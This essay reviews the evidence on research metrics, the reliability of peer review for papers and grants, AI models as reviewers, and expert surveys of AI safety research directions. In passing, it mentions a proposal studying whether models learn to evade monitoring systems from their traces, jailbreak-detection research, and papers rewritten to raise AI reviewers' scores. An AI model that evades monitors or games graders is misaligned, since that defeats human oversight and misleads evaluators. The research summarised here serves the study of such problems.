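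Each laboratory has a power, W, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true. It also has a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are. Effort reduces false positives, which are positive results for hypotheses that are false:

false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Effort also takes time. In each period, a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish positive results on new hypotheses but never negative ones. The laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The formulas then give the following comparison between a laboratory at that level and one that makes the least possible effort:

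| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in each period | 63% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Papers per 100 periods | 8 | 68 |
| Share of those papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

The hasty laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, and an evaluator who counts papers will prefer it.

After each period, an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. To choose the new laboratory's parent, the model draws ten laboratories at random and takes the one that has earned the most credit for its publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods with small random changes, as a student learns from a supervisor. Over a million periods, average effort falls and the share of false findings rises. Hasty methods spread because the laboratories that use them earn more credit and so are chosen as parents more often.

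In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline but did not stop it. Laboratories repeated each other's studies, and when a replication failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times the reward for a new finding.

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" also offers some evidence that real science behaves like its model. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2013 had an average of 22 publications, up from 12.5 for those hired in 2005. Across 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24 and did not improve, although statisticians complained about low power throughout that period. The persistently low power fits the model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that large samples are expensive and most researchers misunderstand statistics.

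The result depends on how likely new hypotheses are to be true. If half of them were true instead of a tenth, the hasty laboratory's advantage would fall from almost nine times to less than three under the same formulas. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) modeled laboratories that can spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and found that this ability promotes better science even under pressure to publish. The decline is therefore not inevitable, but it remains a risk in a field where theory gives little guidance on what to test.

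In alignment, fellowships such as MATS could spread methods quickly. If mentors attract fellows mainly because they publish a lot, their habits will spread whether or not they are good ones.

### Dropping the numbers or repairing them

Defenders of metrics argue that numbers are more objective than peer review. If a funder stops using metrics, somebody still has to decide what to fund, and in a small field that will be a few senior people who know the applicants. With metrics, outsiders can at least cite a number when a panel keeps funding its friends, as Sajindra and Ó Colgáin tried to show with Irish grants.

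*Insular policy feedback*, published in Leiden Madtrics, summarises a study that tests this defence against Lithuania's funding system from 2005 to 2022. The study used policy documents, publication data and 57 interviews. The state paid universities for papers in journals listed in international databases. From 2009, those databases added a number of Lithuanian university journals, so papers in them counted as international output. Policymakers tightened the criteria and eventually named suspended journals whose papers would earn nothing. Universities then paid bonuses for papers in higher-ranked foreign journals, and researchers moved to new outlets. Throughout, many of the same senior scholars did research, ran institutions, evaluated others and made the policy.

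A case study of one country can't show how much of this would have happened anyway, but it does show who made which moves and in what order, which the citation data from Italy can't. It also weakens the defence of metrics, because insiders kept their power under them. They helped to write the rules and were well placed to benefit from them. Abolishing metrics may still give insiders more power. A commenter on the summary, Swapan Taneja, suggests making the criteria public, using independent assessors, and separating the people who design the criteria from those judged by them. A country can arrange this more easily than a field with a few dozen experts, unless the field brings in outsiders.

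Italy has tried two popular fixes, using three indicators instead of one and having a committee of five referees judge everyone who passed the thresholds. Baccini and colleagues conclude that the presence of the indicators was still enough to change behaviour. Excluding self-citations would have removed the easiest way to inflate the indicators, but citation clubs, whose members cite one another, would have remained.

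Clarivate has restored mathematics to its list of highly cited researchers after suppressing the category for two years while it sought a solution to suspected gaming. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* quotes Clarivate's David Pendlebury, who said the problem appeared to be gaming because a single topic had come to dominate the category. Clarivate (2025) credits the return to extra checks and says that it withheld 432 potential awards that year because of implausibly high output. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* reports that Clarivate excluded about 2,400 people in all, up from 2,000 the year before. The increase could mean that the company has become better at catching people or that more people are cheating.

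Ibrahim and colleagues propose a warning sign, the citation concentration index, that anyone with citation data could calculate. A scientist's index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite that scientist at least n times. To adjust for total citations, they multiply the index by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those n papers. No Nobel laureate in their data scored above 2 on the adjusted index, while four scientists from public scandals all scored above 5. Four cases are a small test. The index is also least useful where cheating is easiest, because someone who collects 20 citations from 20 different papers has an index of 1, like most honest researchers.

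In *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), the two mathematical unions ask governments to allocate money by expert assessment instead of metrics, and universities to judge people by their best papers. They also ask individuals to read the work they evaluate and to say in their evaluations that they have done so. The unions cite no trial of this advice, and it does nothing to limit the power of insiders.

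For a funder in a small field, the Italian rules are an example of what to avoid. They set a threshold in advance, let candidates raise their own scores, and rejected anyone below the threshold before a person had read their work. A funder who reads the papers first and uses citations only to question the panel's choices gives applicants much less incentive to inflate their citation counts.

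## How much reviewers' verdicts on papers and grants tell

A funder who uses citations only to question a panel's choices still relies mostly on the panel. The trust that panel deserves depends on whether another panel would have made the same choices, and on whether the work it favours turns out better than the work it rejects. Researchers know much more about agreement between panels than about accuracy, because they can test agreement by adding a second panel, while testing accuracy takes an independent measure of how good the work was.

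### The same papers before two committees

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. NeurIPS is one of the largest. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, also picked at random. Each committee assigned each of these papers at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps settle the decision. The authors replied to the two sets of reviews separately.

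*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the outcomes for the 166 papers that completed review by two committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43, or 26 per cent. That figure should not have surprised many people, since the median guess in an online forecast held before the results came out was about 30 per cent. People were surprised when the same result was stated another way, that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

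Two committees that decided at random would also agree on many papers, because both would reject most of them. If each accepts a share p of the papers, then

expected share of split decisions = 2 × p × (1 − p)

With a quarter of papers accepted, this comes to 37.5 per cent. The real committees split about a third less often than that.

The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees split on 203 of them, or 23.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent expected by chance. A paper accepted by one committee had a 50.6 per cent chance of rejection by the other, and a rejected paper had a 14.9 per cent chance of acceptance. These figures count the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews as agreements. Without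 them, the committees split on 26.6 per cent of papers, compared with 38.7 per cent expected by chance.

Annual submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments but agreement hardly changed, so growth doesn't seem to be what makes reviewers disagree. Some of the splits were close. Area chairs had marked the decisions that could have gone either way, and if a marked decision counts as agreement when the other committee's was just across the line, the share of splits falls to 16.0 per cent. On 24 papers, though, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

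The two committees agreed least about the most promising papers, which NeurIPS gives a talk or a special mention. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for this and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. If the conference had accepted only such papers, one committee would have rejected 88.8 per cent of the other's choices. Area chairs also considered how many people a paper would interest, which may be a more subjective judgement than its quality. But some disagreement would happen anyway, since a small difference in opinion is enough to move a paper on or off a very short list. A funder who supports three applications out of a hundred faces a similar problem.

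Carelessness is probably not the only reason reviewers disagree. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed on which was better about a third of the time, though they presumably knew the work much better than any reviewer did.

### How many reviewers it takes

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

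score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper

Across papers and reviewers, the variance in scores was 1.28 from judgement that reviewers shared, 0.24 from reviewers' leniency, and 1.27 from each reviewer's particular opinion of a paper. Because each reviewer scores several papers, the organisers can estimate leniency and subtract it. The remaining variance is about half shared judgement and half particular opinion.

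From these variances one can work out reliability, the share of the variation in scores that would recur with a different set of judges. Averaging the scores of k independent reviewers leaves the shared part as it is and divides the particular part by k:

reliability = 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / k)

This gives about 0.50 for one reviewer, 0.75 for three and 0.83 for five. Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before.

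If the formula is right, the average scores of two committees of three should correlate at about 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.55 in 2014. In 2021 it was 0.58 for the reviewers' first scores and 0.59 for their final ones. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.55 consistent with their model because they compare it with 0.50, but 0.50 is the prediction for two single reviewers, and 0.55 is the correlation between committee averages. The standard error in 2014 was 0.065, so 0.55 is about three standard errors below 0.75, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

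A more likely explanation is that the reviewers on a committee were not independent. Nearly all the papers behind the estimates went to only one committee, so anything that pushed its members in the same direction looks like quality that every reviewer would see. The members may have come from the same speciality, for example, or moved towards one another during discussion. Discussion can bring members' scores closer together without changing their average, in which case the committee agrees no more with another committee than it did before. The 2021 scores fit this, since discussion barely raised the correlation between committees.

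One can also estimate r, the correlation between two single reviewers, from the committee results. The average of k reviewers has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), so for three reviewers to reach 0.55, r must be about 0.29. Agreement at other venues has been similar or lower. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 between reviewers of the same paper at ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language technology.

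| Independent reviewers | Fitted variances, NeurIPS 2014 | Worked back from the committees' 0.55 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The lower figures are probably the better guide for a funder. On those figures, a panel needs eight or nine reviewers to reach the reliability that the fitted variances predict for three. A small field may not have that many people who know the subject and didn't learn it from one another. A funder can easily collect every reviewer's score before the panel talks, which helps because agreement measured after a discussion makes the panel look more reliable than it is.

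### Consistency is not correctness

Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency between review committees for its own sake. In their example, two committees both accept the papers with the most references, so they agree perfectly but their decisions are worthless. They add that if committees are going to make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones, because committees that share a prejudice all reject the same kind of paper. In a contested field, a funder could quickly raise agreement by choosing every reviewer from one camp.

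To test whether the reviewers had judged the papers correctly, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

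The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The committees accepted papers largely because of their scores, so the accepted papers had a narrow range of high scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and citations. Suppose that scores and citations followed bell curves and correlated at 0.30 across all submissions. The correlation would fall to about 0.15 among the top quarter by score and to about 0.22 among the rest. Cortes and Lawrence did find 0.22 for rejected papers. Their 0.05 for accepted papers is about two standard errors below 0.15, so the narrow range probably accounts for much of the difference, but perhaps not all.

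Reviewers at NeurIPS also recorded whether a paper might have a major impact, and how confident they were in their review. For accepted papers, later citations had a correlation of 0.16 with the impact rating and 0.25 with confidence. Oddly, confidence was the best predictor. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident when a paper is clear, and that clear papers attract more citations.

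Reviewers can also agree because they all know who wrote the paper. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied 10,416 papers with middling scores at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, where reviewers don't see the authors' names. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points when the authors had already posted the paper online under their names, and 0.2 when they had not. If area chairs had held papers from less famous institutions to a higher standard, one would expect those papers to do better later than others with the same score, but they did not. The area chairs may have used the institution as a clue to quality, and the clue may have been accurate on average, but relying on it could still hurt an unknown researcher with a good paper. Anonymous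 review would be hard to arrange in alignment, because many people post their ideas online first and a referee may recognise an argument from the first page.

### What panels can tell about grant applications

A grant application describes research that nobody has done yet, so it should be harder to judge than a paper. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. They had 43 reviewers rate 25 real applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no closer together than ratings of two different applications.

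The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 of them at the first attempt and the rest after revision, so the range of quality was narrow here too. The experiment shows that reviewers could not rank good applications, but it did not test whether they would have recognised a bad one.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied a full range of applications, the 2,705 that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council scored in 2009. They resampled the panel members' scores to simulate the use of other reviewers. Of the 620 grants that the council funded, 59 per cent lost their funding in some of the simulations. This figure is not comparable with NeurIPS's 50.6 per cent, because it counts a grant that loses only occasionally the same as one that loses half the time. The result is more encouraging across all applications.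 The simulated panels always funded 255 and never funded 1,662, so the choice of reviewers made no difference to 71 per cent of applicants. It decided the outcome for the other 788.

The best evidence in favour of grant panels comes from *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which linked the panel scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008, to the work they produced. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. The panels had therefore learned something from the applications that they could not have learned from a CV.

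Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 per cent, where panels make the difficult choices when money is short, and found that the scores distinguished poorly between productive and unproductive grants.

Both analyses can be right. With 130,000 grants, even a weak relationship shows up clearly. But if a difference of one standard deviation in score corresponds to 15 per cent of citations, two applications a fifth of a standard deviation apart differ by only about 3 per cent in expected citations, and luck can easily make two equally good projects differ by far more than that. An agency that makes thousands of awards gains from following its panels' rankings, but a funder who makes ten a year will see almost no benefit from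 ranking the eleventh application below the tenth. This is one argument for drawing lots among applications near the cutoff.

These studies share a limitation with the work on papers. Li and Agha, like Fang and colleagues, had data only on grants that the NIH funded, so they could not compare these with the projects it turned down. They measured success largely by publications and citations, and citation counts are weak evidence that a result is sound. Medical reviewers also mostly agree on what a good trial or a well-run laboratory looks like. Alignment reviewers agree on less, so a panel of them will probably do worse.

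Even so, a panel is useful as a coarse filter. It can screen out applications that nearly any panel would reject, even in a field that has no other signal of quality yet. Its scores are too imprecise for a funder to treat a 7.8 as better than a 7.6.

### What happens when AI helps to write the reviews

Submissions to ICML, a third large machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Finding enough competent reviewers is difficult, and many reviewers now use large language models (LLMs) to help. In 2026 the organisers tested what difference this makes, and Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

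Some reviewers worked under a strict policy that banned LLMs. Others could use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors had agreed to the looser policy for 16,877 papers, and the organisers moved a random tenth of these to the strict one. They accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers they moved and 26.5 per cent of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale of 1 to 6. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7 per cent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better, perhaps partly because of their length.

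In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers themselves to groups. On 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the average difference in score was 0.002 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.07 points either way.

This is good evidence that the choice between the two policies hardly mattered, but much weaker evidence about AI-written reviews, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM. AI-detection software classed 48 per cent of the reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human, compared with 35 per cent in the other group, so the experiment changed the way only about one review in eight was written. If AI involvement raised or lowered a review's score by half a point, the groups would differ by only about 0.06 points, which is within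 the margin of error.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI models review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and at 0.15 with those of human reviewers. By the standard formula, a panel of three such AI reviewers would have a reliability of 0.74, almost the same as the figure calculated from the fitted variances for three human reviewers at NeurIPS. But much of what the AI reviewers agree on is something that people reading the same papers don't see, and a funder who looked only at agreement would miss this and think the panel excellent.

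It is less clear who is right when AI reviewers and people disagree. Baumann and colleagues also examined 8,015 papers from the same conference that had at least one human and one AI-generated review. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82 per cent of the time and the higher AI score 71 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the human scores, since area chairs read them before deciding. An AI reviewer that marked a paper down for a real flaw everyone else had missed would count as wrong if the paper was accepted.

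A more serious objection is that AI reviews are easy to game. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM each paper with its AI review and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers scored the rewrites 0.45 points higher on average, and Baumann and colleagues argue that the changes were mostly stylistic. Hatzel and colleagues point out that the instructions didn't forbid changes of substance. In their own version, they put 984 papers through up to ten rounds of AI review and revision, which under some conditions raised the scores of 36 per cent of them. The same model served as both reviewer and editor, which probably makes gaming easier than it would be for an applicant who doesn't know which model the funder uses. Still, applicants can try several models for a few dollars, which is usually easier than persuading a human referee.

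Hatzel and colleagues also compared six models' scores with those of human reviewers. Giving every paper 2.5 out of 5 would have missed the human scores by 0.68 points on average. Only two of the six models came closer, even with the instructions under which the models' scores best tracked the human ones.

AI reviewers' verdicts can change sharply between versions of the same model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference had decided on them. On 183 random submissions, the share that Anthropic's Claude Opus placed on the accepting side fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6, released in February 2026, and version 5.5, released in September. For Google's Gemini, the share fell by 53 points on 60 papers. No paper moved the other way in either case. Guo traced part of the change to the later Opus listing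 more weaknesses, a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 for the earlier version. When another model checked a sample against the papers, most of the weaknesses listed by each version had support in the text.

The models' rankings were steadier than their verdicts. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions ranked the submissions similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average score of two human reviewers, while a third human reviewer's scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with that average. The confidence interval for the difference between these two correlations just includes zero. The study is a preprint by a single author, who has registered further tests against the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026. If those tests confirm the result, an AI ranking may be about as useful as one more human opinion.

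For now, a funder could reasonably use an AI model as one extra reader, if the same version reads every application in the round and the funder uses only its ranking. A fixed pass mark would be a mistake, since the next version might fail nearly everyone. Three AI readers can't replace three people, because the AI readers' assessments overlap a lot.

### Building better review for alignment

Alignment has lacked a journal, and general machine learning conferences often lack suitable reviewers for its more theoretical work. The Alignment Journal is meant to change this. In September 2026 it announced a senior editorial board of eight and began inviting selected authors to submit, planning to open to everyone in October. Philanthropic funds that support AI safety work are paying for its first year.

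In April, the founders of the Alignment Journal published plans that respond to several of the problems found at NeurIPS. Conference reviewers work unpaid, in a rush, on papers they may not care about. The journal expects to pay roughly 500 to 2,000 dollars for a review. Under one possible schedule, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn 600 dollars. An excellent one delivered two weeks early could earn 1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a "reviewer abstract". This short public guide to an accepted paper describes its strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. It preserves much more of the reviewers' work than a bare acceptance does, and for a funder it may be the most useful thing the journal produces.

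If the journal accepts a paper, it will publish the reviewers' names by default. Reviewers who recommend rejection can stay anonymous, and the founders concede that one could still unfairly block a good paper without being identified. The payments, however, slightly favor acceptance, because reviewers write an abstract only for accepted papers. The system has not yet been properly tested. The founders tried paid reviews at a smaller conference for about 850 dollars per paper. First reports arrived promptly but replies to authors were slow, and the founders could not separate the effect of the money from that of the conference's deadlines.

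One of the journal's criteria suits a contested field well. A paper should be the most valuable thing to read now for "at least some alignment researchers", so it doesn't have to please every camp. The journal's scope is narrower, because the editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared, and will usually reject benchmark papers without review. The work of the theorists described at the start would therefore be easier to publish there than the auditors' work, but a funder should not take that as a sign that the theorists' direction is better.

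LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment essays appear, has used a slower method since 2019. Each winter, its members nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote. Every member has a limited budget, and each further vote for the same post uses up more of it than the last, so members who feel strongly about one post have less left for others. By then, people have had time to use an idea or find the hole in it, and the initial excitement has passed. But the voters belong to the same community as the authors and have read one another's opinions, so a thousand votes are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent reviews. The vote still measures only the forum's opinion, though its opinion a year later is more informative than its first reactions.

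The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, and publishes their evaluations and ratings with the authors' replies, without accepting or rejecting the work. Readers can therefore see where evaluators disagreed, which a journal's decision to accept a paper doesn't show. But The Unjournal concentrates on economics, policy and other social sciences, and one of its planning documents (The Unjournal, 2026) records a broad reluctance to expand into technical AI safety.

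The Alignment Journal could measure how reliable its reviewers are by repeating the NeurIPS experiment, but it would need to send much more than a tenth of its papers to a second set of reviewers. Suppose it receives 100 submissions in a year and has ten of them reviewed twice. If the two sets' scores correlated at 0.55, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.12 to 0.88, which is too wide to be useful. Having all 100 reviewed twice would narrow it to between 0.40 and 0.67. The founders consider 3,000 dollars per paper a reasonable average to spend on reviewers, so reviewing all 100 a second time would cost about 300,000 dollars.

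## Asking experts to compare research directions

A funder choosing between research directions can describe them to a group of experts and ask which they would support. The answers arrive within weeks and can cover work that nobody has started. In AI safety, researchers have tried this with short proposals and with whole research areas, and in both cases the results depended heavily on how the question was asked and who answered it.

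### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE, a set of comparisons between research proposals, to test whether AI models can judge safety research. They first had to find out how much people agree. They started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship run by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, inferred what questions might have motivated them and wrote new proposals to address those questions. After several rounds of selection, the team had 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each, three for each of 45 questions. One question is whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system once it has seen traces of that system, such as delays.

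Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. Each question had two pairs, so Baig and colleagues could measure agreement between people who had not discussed the question with each other.

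Before the discussions, two such people preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. At NeurIPS, the correlation of about 0.29 between single reviewers implies that they would agree on the better of two random papers about 59 per cent of the time. The proposals may have been harder to tell apart than papers because they had all survived the same selection. Nearly three quarters of the proposals' scores were 2s and 3s.

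Agreement this low doesn't mean that the researchers knew nothing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

and 53 per cent agreement corresponds to a q of about 0.62. Two people who are each right 62 per cent of the time disagree often because they make their mistakes on different pairs.

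Discussion raised agreement only among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent. These were less than a fifth of the total. Across all judgements, agreement after discussion was 49 per cent, no higher than before. The 68 per cent comes from about 60 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 12 points. One researcher supplied about half of those comparisons, and that researcher's agreement with the other pair rose by only 2 points. Still, agreement rose for all seven researchers who reported strong confidence after talking. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57 per cent agreement, so the conversations probably did more than pool two opinions.

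In an online discussion of the study, a reader worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Referees with an hour per proposal might agree more.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues transcribed the discussions and had another model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. They did not test remedies, but plausible ones are easy to suggest.

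| Main cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique will generalise | 23% | An experiment, or a forecast to check later |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision by the funder |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A second reading |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
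| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A clearer question |
| Other reasons | 19% | – |

Nearly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or gaps in someone's reading, which a funder can reduce cheaply.

More information may not resolve disagreements about how much weight to give each criterion. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because she saw it as a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

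Two experts can even agree on every fact and still choose differently. In the example of the theorists and auditors competing for 10 million dollars, suppose both experts give the theory 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and the auditing tools 3 and 4. The first expert multiplies the scores and prefers auditing, by 12 to 10. The second gives importance 70 per cent of the weight and tractability 30, and prefers the theory, by 4.1 to 3.3. They differ only in how they combine the scores, which should depend on what the funder wants, and expertise in neural networks doesn't help much with that. A funder who collects only an overall score from each expert may mistake this for a dispute about the research.

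### What the filters do to the 77 per cent

Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree with the labels in the finished benchmark 77 per cent of the time. This is much higher than 53 per cent because most of the benchmark's cases are clear.

A pair of proposals qualified only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The team also paired proposals written for different questions. Only 135 of the roughly 8,500 post-discussion comparisons of this kind met both conditions, and agreement on those was 79 per cent.

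The benchmark then had 166 pairs, 40 of which included the same proposal. The team limited every proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs and brought agreement to 77 per cent. When they chose at random which surplus pairs to drop, agreement ranged from 70 to 82 per cent. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and without them agreement is about 70 per cent on the remaining 52 pairs. Also, 38 of the 92 labels come from one researcher's preferences.

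The estimate could also be too low. When no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, the team compared scores from two different people, one of whom might be a more generous rater. Baig and colleagues report in their summary that agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals.

A test for AI models can reasonably include only clear cases, because its questions need accepted answers. Funders can't leave out the difficult comparisons, which usually decide where the last of the money goes. When experts find two proposals close, the 53 per cent figure is a better guide than the 77 per cent figure.

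### AI models on the same comparisons

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models. Scores ranged from 41 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60 per cent (Fable 5), with an average of 52. If all 19 models had guessed, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and one would expect the best to score about 60 per cent and the worst about 40. The spread among the models therefore looks very much like luck.

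Fable 5 may still have some ability to compare proposals. Its score rose from 48 per cent to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer, and it scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, but only 31 per cent on the 18 pairs written for the same question. The models tended to pick whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. A funder who uses a model as an extra reader could try hiding the call for proposals from it, though 18 pairs are too few to make this a rule.

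Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated with their own overall preferences at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23. Their judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. The models may be poor judges of importance, and the researchers may also have rewarded novelty more than a funder would want. The data can't separate these explanations.

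Another reader in the same online discussion objected that the researchers had talked to each other before giving their final answers, while the models had worked alone. In Baig and colleagues' replies, one of the study's authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. He also argued that a capable model should gain more from extra time to reason than from imitating a conversation.

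The newest model in the comparison dates from July 2026, so the results don't cover Opus 5.5, whose rankings of conference papers looked more promising in Guo's study. They also don't cover other kinds of judgement, such as taste in experiments, on which *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts.

A model can also lose marks on such a test for being right when the researchers are wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which measures how well AI models anticipate the problems and methods that a research community goes on to choose, states this limitation explicitly. It treats a match as agreement with the community, not as proof of quality. An unmatched proposal could be a good idea that everyone overlooked. In a blinded comparison, though, experts judged the unmatched AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than equally unmatched human papers, so in their opinion the models'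 unusual choices reflected more than different preferences.

### A ranking built on three ratings

A funder usually needs to compare whole areas before comparing proposals. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, of whom 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each area received about five assessments on average.

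The survey defined importance as agreement that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage. Tractability was agreement that an extra 10 million dollars over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues then ranked the areas by

promise = average importance × average tractability

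The ranking left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, including everything under privacy, fairness and accountability. Research on how new capabilities emerge as models grow came first, with a promise score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. But only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the average would have been 4.33 and the promise score about 18.4, which would have put the area sixth. A 4 would have put it third.

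The score for the area with the most ratings, detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities, is more stable. Sixteen people rated it, and it ranked sixth with a promise score of 18.59. If one rater changed their importance rating by two points, that score would move by only about 0.5. Even so, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 20, which covers most of the top fifteen places. The order within the top fifteen therefore means very little, although the gap between the top of the list and the bottom, where promise falls below 5, is probably real.

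More respondents would not remove every problem. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of the first authors whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and asked people to rate the areas they knew. Someone who has spent years on a subject probably thinks it important. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, which is less surprising if many were rating their own field. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how many did. Different people also rated different areas, so one area can score higher than another because its raters were more generous.

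The rankings also depend on how the criteria are defined. The tractability question asked about measurable progress within two years, which put theoretical areas at a disadvantage, and they mostly ranked low. Access control, which limits who can use an AI system and how, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. A funder with $100 million and ten years might reasonably put it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues discuss this problem and list the important but less tractable areas separately.

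Respondents disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures. The variance in their ratings was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, on a scale where an even split between 1s and 5s gives a variance of 4. They disagreed next most about feature and circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, and then about the security of data centres. Ratings of the importance of feature and circuit analysis were sharply divided between enthusiasts and sceptics, with a variance of 2.95, so the average of 3.43 does not mean that most respondents were mildly interested.

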